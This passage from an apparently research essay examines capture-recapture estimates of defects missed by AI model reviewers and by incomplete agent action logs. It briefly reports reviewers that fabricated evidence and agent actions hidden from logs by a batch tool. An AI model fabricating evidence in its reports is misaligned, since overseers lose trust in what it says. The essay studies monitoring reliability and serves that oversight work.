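It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then check the note for each one. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. A sequence of separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the correct notes. A single prompt that let the model reason flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the correct ones. On real notes from commercial products, both methods raised far more false alarms until the researchers reset the threshold of the single prompt.

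Both methods checked the same notes, so their results can be used to test capture-recapture on omissions. Fox and colleagues grouped the notes by the 112 consultations they came from. Both methods flagged a flawed note for 52 consultations, only the single prompt did for 25, only the separate steps did for 7, and neither did for 28. Capture-recapture estimates the number missed by both as 25 × 7 / 52, or about 3, but the real number is 28.

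The two methods share more misses when notes are counted individually. They flagged 108 and 72 of the 293 notes, which leaves at least 113 that both missed. They were weakest on 57 notes in which the fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere, for instance as a reason for the treatment. The single prompt flagged four of these and the separate steps flagged none, which leaves 53 that both missed. Some users wouldn't count such a note as defective, since the information is still there.

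Two reviewers can also miss the same defect because they check an agent's work against the same list of requirements. Neither will look for a requirement that the list leaves out, just as Gun's models had no access to the clauses outside their selected passages. It is safer to have each reviewer draw up its own list from the user's request.

Stronger models report missing items more often, but they aren't necessarily better at identifying what is actually missing. Chen and colleagues asked models to correct answer keys that had wrong or missing entries. Two smaller Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries, but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger Qwen model restored 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported entries to keys that were already complete.

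In an easier version, GPT-5.1 saw all 15 candidate words and a simple rule such as "contains a double letter". It restored 64% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that lacked nothing, a difference small enough to be chance. It did clearly better on wrong entries, catching 94% of them while flagging entries in 64% of the keys that had none. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first raised its score for writing such lists itself from 0.67 to 0.98, so a reasoning model might also review them much better, at least when the rule is this simple, though requirements in a user's request are rarely so mechanical.

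No published study seems to have counted how many omissions two different models both miss. Song's experiment comes closest, with 30 missing functions among its 150 planted errors. On average, Claude found 19% of the missing functions, GPT-5.4 found 21%, and two Gemini models found 14% and 17%. GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models saw the original request and Claude did not, but this made little visible difference. Song doesn't report overlap for this type of error, but the averages imply that Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed between 60% of the missing functions, if they never found the same one, and 79%, if Claude found only ones that GPT-5.4 also found. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 64%. Anyone with access to Song's records, which list the errors each session found, could calculate the actual figure.

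Omissions also pull the estimate down, because both reviewers find them less often than other types of error, such as factual errors. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found each type of error independently, at Song's average rates for the five types, the estimated total would be about 128 instead of 150. That would explain nearly half the shortfall in the actual estimate of 102.

Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checked patient messages drafted by AI and caught omissions about as often as other errors, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each. If that holds more generally, capture-recapture will do worse with model reviewers on incomplete work than its record with human inspectors suggests.

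### Work with many defects

Reviewers can also miss defects because there are so many others to report. In Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, the model Qwen2.5-32B planted one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in real source files, and five models, including Qwen2.5-32B itself, had to name every type of vulnerability present. These are two sets of results for C code:

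| Vulnerabilities per file | Llama-3.3-70B: recall | Average number found | GPT-4o-mini: recall | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 30% | 2.7 |

Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as giving up after a few findings. The averages suggest something less abrupt, since the models found more defects as the number present rose, but their findings increased much more slowly. Llama's recall also fell on JavaScript, from 93% to 43%, but rose on Python, from 51% to 59%.

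The size of the drop is uncertain. If the planting model sometimes failed to insert all nine vulnerabilities, recall on those files would look worse than it was. But Gupta and colleagues warn in the later version of this work that the files at some levels contain too many vulnerabilities of one type, which inflates the scores. The models are also several generations old.

Capture-recapture assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding one defect doesn't depend on what else it finds. A reviewer that stops early breaks this assumption, because each defect it reports takes up a place that another could have had. This need not spoil the estimate. Suppose a file has nine defects and each of two reviewers reports four. If each picks its four at random, they will share 1.8 on average, and 4 × 4 / 1.8 gives the right total of nine. Everything depends on whether they stop at the same ones:

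| Shared finds | Distinct defects found | Estimated total | Implied misses | Real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | none (Chapman: 24) | 16 | 1 |

Suppose a file has nine defects and both reviewers report only the four most obvious. The estimate is then that no defects remain, although five do. If one reviewer starts at the top of the file and the other at the bottom, or they look for different things, they may have one finding in common or none, and the estimate is far too high. For a single short file, one more shared finding can halve the estimate, and one fewer can double it.

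An estimate from two general reviews will more often be too low than too high, since defects that are obvious to one model tend to be obvious to another. The repeated security scans fit this, because one Claude setting matched the same 25 findings in every run. Specialised prompts make an overestimate more likely.

Pooling files causes a further, smaller underestimate. If nine C files have one vulnerability each and a tenth has nine, there are 18 in total. Two independent reviewers with Llama's recall would produce an estimate of about 16, because they would find nearly all the vulnerabilities in the first nine files but less than half of those in the tenth.

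Users can make reviewers stop early by asking each one for "the five most important problems". Two good reviewers should then give nearly the same five, and the overlap will suggest that the work has hardly any others. Asking for every defect removes that limit, but Pushkar and colleagues asked for all vulnerabilities and still got short lists. Another check is to have the agent fix the reported defects and then start fresh reviews. If these find many defects that were present before the fixes but that the first estimate didn't allow for, the more obvious defects had probably kept reviewers from reporting them.

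## Invented findings and findings that do not match up

Blind spots that reviewers share make the estimate too low. Invented defects and overlooked matches between the lists make it too high.

Suppose two independent reviewers each find 60 of 100 defects and have 36 in common. The estimated total is then 60 × 60 / 36, or 100, which is correct. If each also reports 20 false findings of its own, the lists grow to 80 but still share only 36, and the estimate rises to 80 × 80 / 36, or about 178. If instead all the findings are real but the user overlooks a quarter of the matches, the overlap falls from 36 to 27, and the estimate rises to 60 × 60 / 27, or about 133.

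A reviewer's precision is the share of its findings that are real, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. If no false finding appears on both lists, false findings multiply the estimate by 1 / (first precision × second precision), here 1 / (0.75 × 0.75), or 1.78. Overlooked matches multiply it by 1 / (share of matches recognised), here 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. Together, the two errors raise the estimate to 237.

The table also includes three errors that lower the estimated number of misses:

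| Situation | Findings per list | Shared | Distinct findings | Estimated total | Implied misses | Real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 false findings each, all different | 80 | 36 | 124 | 178 | 54 | 16 |
| A quarter of the matches overlooked | 60 | 27 | 93 | 133 | 40 | 16 |
| 20 false findings each, all the same | 80 | 56 | 104 | 114 | 10 | 16 |
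| Nine pairs of different defects taken for matches | 60 | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 16 |
| Dependent reviewers, 9 different false findings each | 69 | 48 | 90 | 99 | 9 | 28 |

Briand and colleagues point out that an overestimate leads to at most another round of reading. This is less reassuring with model reviewers, because another review adds new false findings, most of which no earlier reviewer reported. The estimate may therefore stay high however many defects the reviewers have already found.

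### When the errors cancel

In the last row of the table, the reviewers tend to find the same defects. Each finds 60 real defects, and 48 of these are on both lists, which would give an estimate of 75 if there were no false findings. Nine false findings on each list raise the estimate to 69 × 69 / 48, or 99, almost exactly the true total.

The user would expect 9 more defects when 28 are still unfound, because the 90 distinct findings on the lists include 18 false ones. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss this error, since the estimate of 99 defects is close to the true total of 100. If the user then checks the findings and deletes the false ones, the estimate gets worse, with the total dropping to 75 and the implied number of misses to 3.

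Leaving the false findings in does not reliably correct the estimate, because whether the errors cancel depends on how many false findings there are. With 3 on each list, the estimate would be 83, and with 20 it would be 133. A test of capture-recapture on work with known defects should therefore report the reviewers' precision and the overlap between their real finds, as well as the estimated total.

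### A test with one complete list

The effect of false findings is easiest to isolate when one of the two lists is complete. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) had such a list in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. It was for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude released on November 20, 2026. The proof fills about 175,000 files and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Volunteers began to shorten it by deleting unused declarations (named definitions and lemmas). One change deleted eight declarations, and another restored six of them three minutes later because they were in use. A text search had missed those uses, in one case because the name came after a dot.

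Lean's compiled files show which declarations each part of the proof uses. Takamatsu and colleagues took this index as both the first list and the true answer. The second list came from simple programs that searched the source text of 1,000 randomly chosen files for the same uses:

| Uses counted | Text search | Uses proposed | Correct | Precision | Recall | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
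| Between files (74,660) | Simple | 14,704 | 12,025 | 81.8% | 16.1% | 1.22 |
| Between files (74,660) | Resolves shortened names | 38,572 | 33,711 | 87.4% | 45.2% | 1.14 |
| Within a file (13,343) | Simple | 13,404 | 12,988 | 96.9% | 97.3% | 1.03 |
| Within a file (13,343) | Resolves shortened names | 9,531 | 9,283 | 97.4% | 69.6% | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the others by algebra. Let C be the number of uses in the complete index, T the number that the text search proposes and M the number on both lists. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is C × T / M. Since C is also the true number, the estimate divided by the truth is T / M, which is one over the precision of the text search. This ratio does not depend on recall, M / C, which is why the two searches within files can give the same ratio even though one found 97% of the uses and the other 70%.

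Takamatsu and colleagues say that the ratio is an identity that any text search would satisfy, so it is not a discovery. They also measure the precision, which is low enough to matter even for a search that a programmer might reasonably write. In their example of a misleading interval, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 90,654 to 91,930 for the simple search between files, but the true number is 74,660.

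Two model reviewers are in a different position, because neither list is complete. If p1 and p2 are the chances that each reviewer finds a defect, and p12 the chance that both do, the estimate divided by the truth tends to

(p1p2 / p12) × 1 / (first precision × second precision) × 1 / (share of matches recognised)

provided that the false findings are all different. A complete first list has p1 = 1 and p12 = p2, so the first factor equals 1 whatever the second list contains. The Lean test therefore excludes dependence between the lists by design. With two incomplete lists, positive dependence pulls the first factor below 1, and false findings on either list push the estimate up. Takamatsu and colleagues leave a test with two text searches for later work. Such a test would resemble model review more closely, since both searches would miss any use that Lean fills in automatically and that never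 appears in the text.

### How precise model reviewers are

Published precision figures vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about what to count as false. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini review 174 code changes, each containing one known bug. Only 3% to 5% of the comments identified the known bug, but a model judge rated 48% to 84% of all the comments as useful.

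The lower figure greatly understates precision, since code can contain other bugs. In *Active-SWE* (2026), human experts compared validated bugs that models had reported with the bugs on record for the same code. The record contained only 9.6% of GPT-5.5's validated bugs and 48% of Claude Opus 4.8's, so scoring against it alone would have counted the rest as false. Song's reviewers had an average precision of 21% to 35%, but that figure also counts any real defect that nobody planted as a false finding.

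The higher figure depends on the judge. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), from the same group, three models judged the same comments by GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek V4 Flash considered 36.6% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8% and GPT-5.4 95.5%. If two independent reviewers had no false findings in common and both had a precision of 36.6%, 74.8% or 95.5%, the estimate would be 7.5, 1.8 or 1.1 times the true number of defects, respectively. A user who relied on a model judge to correct for false findings could therefore get very different estimates depending on the judge.

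A comment judged "useful" also may not point to a real defect. The label includes suggestions about style, and the prompt told the judges to reject a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The judges saw the comment, a description of the known bug and the names of the files changed in the fix, but not the code under review, so they couldn't check whether the comment was true. People found the task hard too. When three experienced developers labelled 60 comments as identifying the known bug, as another valid suggestion or as noise, each pair agreed on only 48% to 75% of them.

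Checking findings against the code can give a better picture, though only a few published figures rest on it. If two reviewers each had the precision of roughly 85% found in Paina and colleagues' search for bugs, and had no false findings in common, the estimate would be inflated by 38%. Precision can be much lower in security review. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in security libraries and other software, in which further checks rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected vulnerabilities. The remaining 21% isn't a typical precision, because some of those rejections may have been wrong and the search was designed to produce many candidates.

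The prompt also affects how often reviewers reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six models judge programs whose correctness had been audited. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Many of the rejected programs turned out to be defective, so even an audited answer key can make reviewers look less precise than they are. A capture-recapture estimate needs written findings, so a user can't avoid the extra false findings by asking only for verdicts.

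### False findings that several models share

A false finding that appears on both lists has a different effect, because it adds to the overlap. In the table above, 20 shared false findings raise the estimated total to 114 but lower the implied number of misses from 16 to 10, because a larger share of each list now matches the other.

Agarwal reports an extreme case in which ten review agents unanimously confirmed a flaw that did not exist in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the program reacts to altered ones. A fresh session then compiled the library, ran three test cases, and found that the reactions an attacker would need to tell apart were identical. All the agents had assumed that a correctly formatted message would yield the right key, which is true of the original message but not of the altered ones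 an attacker would send. For another library, three agents misread the byte order in a specification in the same way.

Different models can share such errors too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined questions on which four models gave the same wrong answer. On one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Reviewers that make the same mistake might all object to a report that correctly gives the value per gram.

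Outdated knowledge is another likely source of invented findings. Song sorted the unmatched findings of reviewers from other companies by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Two models trained before a tool came out could easily both make that claim about an agent's good work. Nobody validated Song's keyword sorting, so the exact share is uncertain.

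Agreement between reviewers is therefore a poor substitute for checking a finding. Filtering by agreement would also ruin the estimate, because if the user keeps only the findings that both reviewers reported, no singletons (findings reported by only one reviewer) remain, and every formula gives an estimate of zero for what is left to find.

### When two descriptions count as one defect

Log records can usually be matched by time and identifier, but two reviewers' findings may share only their meaning, so the result can depend on the rule for matching them. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* when they estimated how many useful instructions a prompt could contain. For each of five tasks, a model produced 60 short phrases, such as "no filler words", in each of three runs. A program then grouped the phrases by word overlap,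 measured as the number of words two phrases shared divided by the number of different words in the two combined.

When two items had to share at least half their words to count as the same, nearly every item counted as new, and the supply seemed unlimited. When a quarter was enough, the same items gave estimated totals from about 191 to 550, depending on the task. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply seems to run out depends on how finely one divides the items, not on the task. If all 180 items had counted as different, their version of Chao's formula would have given an estimated total of 16,290.

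Word overlap would be just as treacherous for defects. Consider three findings about an accounting program:

- "The total is rounded before tax is added"
- "Tax is applied to an already rounded total"
- "The total is rounded before shipping is added"

The first two describe the same defect but share only 4 of their 11 distinct words (36%), so the strict rule would separate them and the loose rule would combine them. The first and third share 6 of their 8 distinct words (75%), so both rules would combine them, even if they concern two functions that need separate fixes.

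A reviewer may also report several defects as one. In the accounting example at the start, the first reviewer listed ten findings, the second listed eight, and five matched. Suppose that one of the matches is the first reviewer's complaint that "the form doesn't validate its inputs", and that the second reviewer listed three unvalidated fields separately. The user has at least three ways to count this:

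| Treatment of the broad finding | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total | Implied misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match it to one of the three fields | 10 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 3 |
| Split it into three | 12 | 8 | 7 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| Merge the three fields into one | 10 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 1 |

Whether to split a single finding changes the implied number of misses from three to one or less. Splitting is reasonable if the first reviewer clearly meant all three fields, but a vague complaint shouldn't count as finding every defect it might cover. The number of findings in a single list can also be unclear. Neef and colleagues found security reports that stated one number of findings but described a different number, so they counted the findings described.

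Locations help to decide whether two findings match, but they aren't enough. Song's program gave a finding 3 points for the right line number or 1 for being within five lines, up to 4 for matching keywords, and 1 for the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match. A reviewer could therefore get credit for an irrelevant complaint about the right line, or for a finding of the right type a few lines away that had no keywords in common with the planted error. A strict rule on line numbers, like the one Tal and colleagues used, can instead count one defect as two. Omissions have no line number, so one reviewer may assign a missing test to the test file and another to the function that needs it.

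### Checking and matching before counting

Findings should be checked before they are matched, so that false ones don't enter the counts. Each reviewer can be asked to give the file and line, quote the relevant code, and state the harm the defect would cause. For an omission, it should quote the requirement instead of the code. A program can confirm that the quoted text exists, which is worth doing because Stone reports cases of fabricated evidence. This check won't catch a false conclusion drawn from real code, as in the OpenSSL case.

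To establish whether a finding is real, someone has to read the source or run a test. Tests can also mislead. In one of Agarwal's cases, a program written to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation, not a leak from the library. A reviewer's severity rating is little help in deciding which findings to check. Song's reviewers from other companies labelled 70% of their matched findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched ones.

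Whoever checks the findings should not know how many reviewers reported each one, because they may be quicker to dismiss a finding that only one reviewer noticed. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a quarter of the 24 real singletons from each of the two independent reviewers at the start of this section. The estimate is then 54 × 54 / 36, or 81. The list contains 72 defects, so the estimate implies that 9 are missing, when 28 are. Even careful checkers reject real defects. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in an image-colour library because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent later triggered the flaw with 4.8 kilobytes, and it received an official vulnerability number.

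The user can then match the remaining findings. They can count two findings as the same defect if one specific repair would resolve both, and split a broad finding if it needs separate repairs. Lists of ten and eight findings have only 80 possible pairs, so one person can compare them all, and a second person can independently judge the doubtful ones.

Long lists need a quicker matching method. Official statisticians have the same problem when they estimate a population's size from two sets of records linked by names and dates. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) explains that missed links make the records look less complete than they are, while false links can make them look more complete. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, proposes an estimator that corrects for such errors and discusses how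 large a sample to rematch to measure them. In the simplest case, if careful rematching shows that a program recognises 75% of the true matches and makes no false ones, the user can divide its 27 matches by 0.75 to get the correct 36.

With a dozen findings, such a correction would be less reliable than comparing them all by hand. A more informative approach is to calculate the estimate twice, once with every doubtful pair counted as a match and once with none. For the accounting program, if two of the five matches are doubtful, the estimated total is 16 with both counted and 27 with neither, which implies 3 or 12 misses.

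## Counting the actions missing from an agent's logs

Capture-recapture can work on AI agents, at least when the lists come from logs instead of reviewers. Theodoro tested it on a system that kept a full count of the agents' actions, and chose the main method and the pass mark before the test.

An agent's log lists the actions it took, such as changing a customer's record or sending an email. Logs are often incomplete, for example because a program that forwards the records crashes. To estimate how many actions no log recorded, the method treats each log as a reviewer and each action as a defect.

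The formulas also apply to model reviewers, as does the error that arises when two lists miss the same things, but the success rates do not. Logging an action doesn't require judging whether anything is wrong, logs normally contain no invented actions, and identifiers can make their records easy to match. Each run in the main test also had more than 300 actions, whereas a review often finds about a dozen defects.

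### Two logs that fail together

In the live test, two programs replayed recorded sessions in which language-model agents had worked through tickets. Three sources recorded the actions:

- One telemetry log came from the programs that sent the agents' requests. (Telemetry is the record that software sends out about its own activity.)
- A second telemetry log came from the software that received the requests.
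- The end state was the data as it stood after the run, together with any outgoing messages.

Each telemetry log passed through its own relay, a program that forwards records. In the main condition, Theodoro killed both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so both logs lost records from the same period. The end state didn't depend on the relays, but it didn't show any action that a later one overwrote or undid.

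Theodoro then checked how often each method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions:

| Sources | Runs in which the interval held the true count |
|---|---|
| Both telemetry logs and the end state | 269 of 277 (97%) |
| The same, counting 23 excluded runs as failures | 269 of 300 (90%) |
| The two telemetry logs alone | 10 of 277 (4%) |
| Gaps in the numbering of the telemetry records | 34 of 277 (12%) |

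The aim was to show that the interval contains the true count of missing actions at least 90% of the time. For the 277 runs included, that rate is estimated to be between 94.4% and 98.5%, which meets the target. If the 23 excluded runs are counted as failures, the range is 85.7% to 92.6%, so the rate could be below 90%.

Theodoro excluded those runs for technical faults, mostly requests that went out more than a quarter of a second late. Judging by the laptop's power log, sleep and a low battery probably caused most of the delays. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left complete records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them, so the exclusions probably didn't hide many failures. A bigger concern is that the runs reused the same 216 sessions, so they aren't fully independent tests. Theodoro couldn't rule out that they were dependent enough to overturn the result.

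In a smaller set of runs, each relay had its own outage and one of the sending programs also died. Estimates from the two telemetry logs alone succeeded in 9 of 51 runs, compared with 49 of 51 when the end state was included. Separate outages were not enough to make the two-log estimate reliable, probably because each one still removed a whole stretch of records. The estimate comes out too low if the two stretches overlap, and too high if they don't, because each log then fills the other's gap.

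### Why the end state rescued the estimate

The 277 runs contained 92,092 actions in total. The calculation with all three sources goes as follows:

1. Merge the two telemetry logs into one list, which contains 76,617 actions. The overlap between the two logs no longer enters the calculation, so it doesn't matter that they fail together.
2. Look for these actions in the end state. It shows 46,294 of them, or 60.4%.
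3. Count the actions that appear in the end state but in neither telemetry log. There are 9,223.
4. Assume that the end state also shows 60.4% of everything the telemetry lost. The telemetry then lost 9,223 / 0.604, or about 15,264 actions.
5. Add the two numbers. The estimated total is 91,881, only 211 below the true one.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate with the merged telemetry as the first list and the end state as the second, which gives 76,617 × 55,517 / 46,294. Theodoro estimated each run separately, with a typical error of about four actions.

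The estimate is very different when it uses only the two telemetry logs. In an average run of 332 actions, 56 appeared in neither log, but the overlap between the logs implied that fewer than two were missing from both.

The fourth step works because a later action is about as likely to overwrite a change whether or not the relays were down when the agent made it. The end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs lost and 60.4% of the rest. Although it missed about 40% of all the actions, compared with 19% and 30% for the telemetry logs, it was useful because it missed them for a different reason.

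The error in the estimate follows from those two shares. If the telemetry lost L actions, and the end state shows a share s of these and a share r of the rest, then

error = L × (s − r) / r

The shares were close partly because the sessions started at different times, so an outage hit each one at a different point. The end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session and 81% of those from the last fifth, presumably because later actions had less time to be overwritten. If every outage had hit the first fifth of every session, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of the lost actions.

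### Failures that leave no sign

Theodoro also ran tests with complete logs, deleting records by program to see what would break the estimate. With exact matching and records lost one at a time, the interval held the true count about 95% of the time. Each of these problems lowered that rate:

| Problem | Interval held the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, in office tasks | 89.3% |
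| The same, in infrastructure tasks | 40.1% |
| A batch tool whose separate actions no log lists | 75.9% |
| Logs that lose all of a script's records together | 46.9% |
| 20% more loss among actions that the end state can't show | 18.7% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% |

Matching by effect fails because it counts different actions as one when they have the same effect. The agent used the batch tool for 86% of its actions. This tool let it run many operations with a single call, and the logs recorded only the call.

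The 18.7% result is the most worrying for reviewers. The extra loss fell on actions that couldn't be seen in the end state either, which violates the assumption in the fourth step. Even 10% more loss lowered the success rate to 64.7%.

The output gave no sign of this failure. With 20% more loss, the intervals were barely wider than before. They widened enough to contain the true count 91% of the time again only when the extra loss reached 80%, and by then they spanned about 1,900 actions on average, compared with 39 without the extra loss. An estimate that some actions are missing does not reveal the problem either, because the method reported missing actions in 99.5% of the tests with the batch tool and in every test without it.

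When logs lose actions in blocks, a wider interval based on how much the recorded shares vary between sessions partly corrects the problem. It raised the success rate from about 56% to 95% in the office tasks, and the live test used it too. But when all three logs of a session shared the same loss rate, it raised the success rate only from 43% to 50%. The same problem could arise when a piece of work is unusually hard for every reviewer.

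### Six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions, and checking them requires examining how the logs work. The right-hand column lists inferences about what each condition would mean for a review.

| Condition for logs | Possible counterpart in a review |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action, since otherwise nobody needs an estimate | Nobody has a complete list of the defects |
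| Records of the same action can be matched exactly | Findings of the same defect can be matched reliably |
| At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it took, and neither loses a batch as a whole | At least two reviewers cover every part of the work, and neither skips a whole file or section |
| One source is of a different kind | One source finds defects by different means |
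| That source shows as large a share of the actions the other logs all lost as of the rest | That source finds as large a share of the defects the models all missed as of the rest |
| The interval allows for loss in blocks | The interval allows for a reviewer missing a group of related defects |

The main live test didn't test these conditions separately. For example, it had no batch tool, so the third condition was only an assumption. The test also covered only one system, and the author chose the tasks, which determined how much the end state would not show.

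### A different kind of source for reviews

Two language models may resemble the two telemetry logs, since shared training or a shared prompt can make them miss the same defects. Tests, a check of the final state or a human reviewer may resemble the end state. Static analysis, in which a program checks code against fixed rules without running it, may also resemble the end state. These comparisons are inferred from the log results, and no published study seems to have tested them with model reviewers.

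Census statisticians add a third list for a similar reason. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists of people are often correlated, and that this can't be detected from the two lists alone. Adding administrative records to the census and its follow-up survey lets statisticians assess the dependence between pairs of lists.

Take again the two reviewers who find 72 of 100 defects between them and miss 28, while their overlap gives an estimate of 75. The user now merges their lists and adds a third source:

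| Third source | Finds among the 72 | Finds among the 28 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that find half of each group | 36 | 14 | 100 |
| Tests that find fewer of the missed defects | 36 | 7 | 86 |
| Tests that find none of the missed defects | 36 | 0 | 72 |
| Tests that find more of the missed defects | 36 | 21 | 114 |
| A third model with similar blind spots | 54 | 6 | 80 |

The tests in the first row give a better estimate than the third model, even though they find only 50 defects and the model finds 60. A source can also be too different from the models, as the second-to-last row shows. Tests that are especially good at catching what the models miss would be the best choice for finding defects, but they would make the estimate too high.

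An older experiment with people shows both effects. For Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, 27 students checked the code of two simulated railway-signalling programs by reading it, and 36 others tested the programs by running them. Each program had eight planted faults. The researchers recorded how often each fault escaped each group, which gives the expected results for any pair of students:

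| Pair | Both miss, per 100 faults | Estimated total | Implied misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4 | 84 | 8 |
| Two testers | 30.6 | 79 | 9 |
| One of each | 18.9 | 106 | 25 |

The last two columns come from applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the published miss rates. Two people using the same method miss some of the same faults because those faults are harder to find with that method. For example, 78% of the code readers missed one fault that only 19% of the testers missed, while 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed another. A pair made up of one reader and one tester therefore found more faults, and its estimate of the total was much closer to the truth. That estimate was 99 for one program and 115 for the other, so the same two methods can suit one piece of work better than another.

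Littlewood and colleagues prove the general rule. If a(i) and b(i) are the chances that two methods miss fault i, and each method's result on a given fault doesn't affect the other's, then

joint-miss rate = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

If we use the same method twice, the covariance is the variance of a, which can't be negative, so the estimate is too low unless every fault is equally hard to find. With two different methods, the covariance can be positive, zero or negative, and the estimate is right only when the covariance is zero.

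### Humans, tests and static analysis

A human's list of criticisms can help show how much model reviewers overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI reviewers from different companies with human reviewers on 82 scientific papers. On average, one AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms. Three independent AI reviewers would together have raised about 61%, but these three raised only 46%. Two comments also made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 5.1% of pairs from an AI and a human and 3.4% of pairs from two humans. The AI reviewers could list only five points each, while people averaged about nine, which makes the difference look larger than it is.

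The gap can be much wider. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to instruction files, which tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. Three review agents, running models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, raised 75, 62 and 25 of these concerns. Together they raised 132 different concerns, 105 of them found by only one agent and 24 by exactly two. From this overlap, Chao's bound gives a total of at least about 285, which means at least 153 missed concerns. The agents actually missed 1,780. Many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist at all, and about a third of the OpenAI agent's reviews were brief dismissals. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary defects.

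Pairing a human with a model can also make the estimate far too high. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, found that GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, repeated only 10% of 447 suggestions that people had made about code. About 40% of a sample of its other comments were meaningful. If that share holds for the rest, the two lists together contain about 920 real suggestions, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is more than 5,000. The true number is unknown, but the overlap may be small because the people and the model commented on different kinds of problems, as models given different specialised prompts do.

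Static analysis has a similar limitation. *Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) compared language models with conventional analysis tools on "code smells", which are signs of poor design. The models often did better on three kinds, but two others were hard for both. Defects like these last two would be missing from every list. A tool that finds nothing, like Semgrep in the WordPress tests, doesn't help either, because it shares no findings with the models.

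Tests run the code, so they have different weaknesses from a model that only reads it. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that tests written by an agent often couldn't distinguish right from wrong repairs, and that some favoured the wrong ones. Models that judged repairs without running them could rely on superficial cues. But an agent that writes both the program and its tests may misunderstand the user's request in the same way in both, so tests from someone who hasn't seen the agent's work are a safer third source.

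### An experiment with model reviewers

An experiment would need work with known defects, two model reviewers and a third source that works independently of them. It would mainly measure the share of defects the third source finds among those at least one model found, and among those both models missed. If the two shares are about equal, the merged estimate should be close to the truth, as it was for the logs. As a control, the procedure should be repeated with a third model in place of the third source. If the third model improves the estimate just as much, the benefit comes from having another list, not from using a different kind of source.

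Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a partial template in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. They planted errors in scientific papers and had six models look for them using the same review system. The best model found 71.6% of the errors, and all six together found 83.3%. If the models' misses had been independent, the six together would have missed only 0.7% of the errors instead of 16.7%. Some planted errors may not have been real errors, since a manual check of 40 found two that were not and five that were doubtful.

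A Gemini model wrote those errors and a Claude model filtered them, so they may also be the kind that models notice easily. Defects that people found after the work was in use would be a better test, especially if they included omissions. The experiment would also have to be large. If tests find half of the joint misses, the measured share would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 28 joint misses and about 3 with 300.

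## Correcting for dependence, and checking the estimate

Many users have two or three model reviewers and no source of a different kind. The reviewers' lists can't show how many defects they all missed, so any formula for correcting the estimate needs either an assumption or information from outside the panel.

### Different totals behind the same lists

Two reviewers have found 72 defects, 48 of them on both lists and 12 on each list alone. Two quite different pieces of work would produce these numbers on average:

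| | First piece of work | Second piece of work |
|---|---|---|
| Its defects | 75, each found by either reviewer with probability 0.8 | 45 that every reviewer finds, and 75 that each finds with probability 0.2 |
| On both lists | 48 | 48 |
| On the first list only | 12 | 12 |
| On the second list only | 12 | 12 |
| On neither list | 3 | 48 |
| True total | 75 | 120 |

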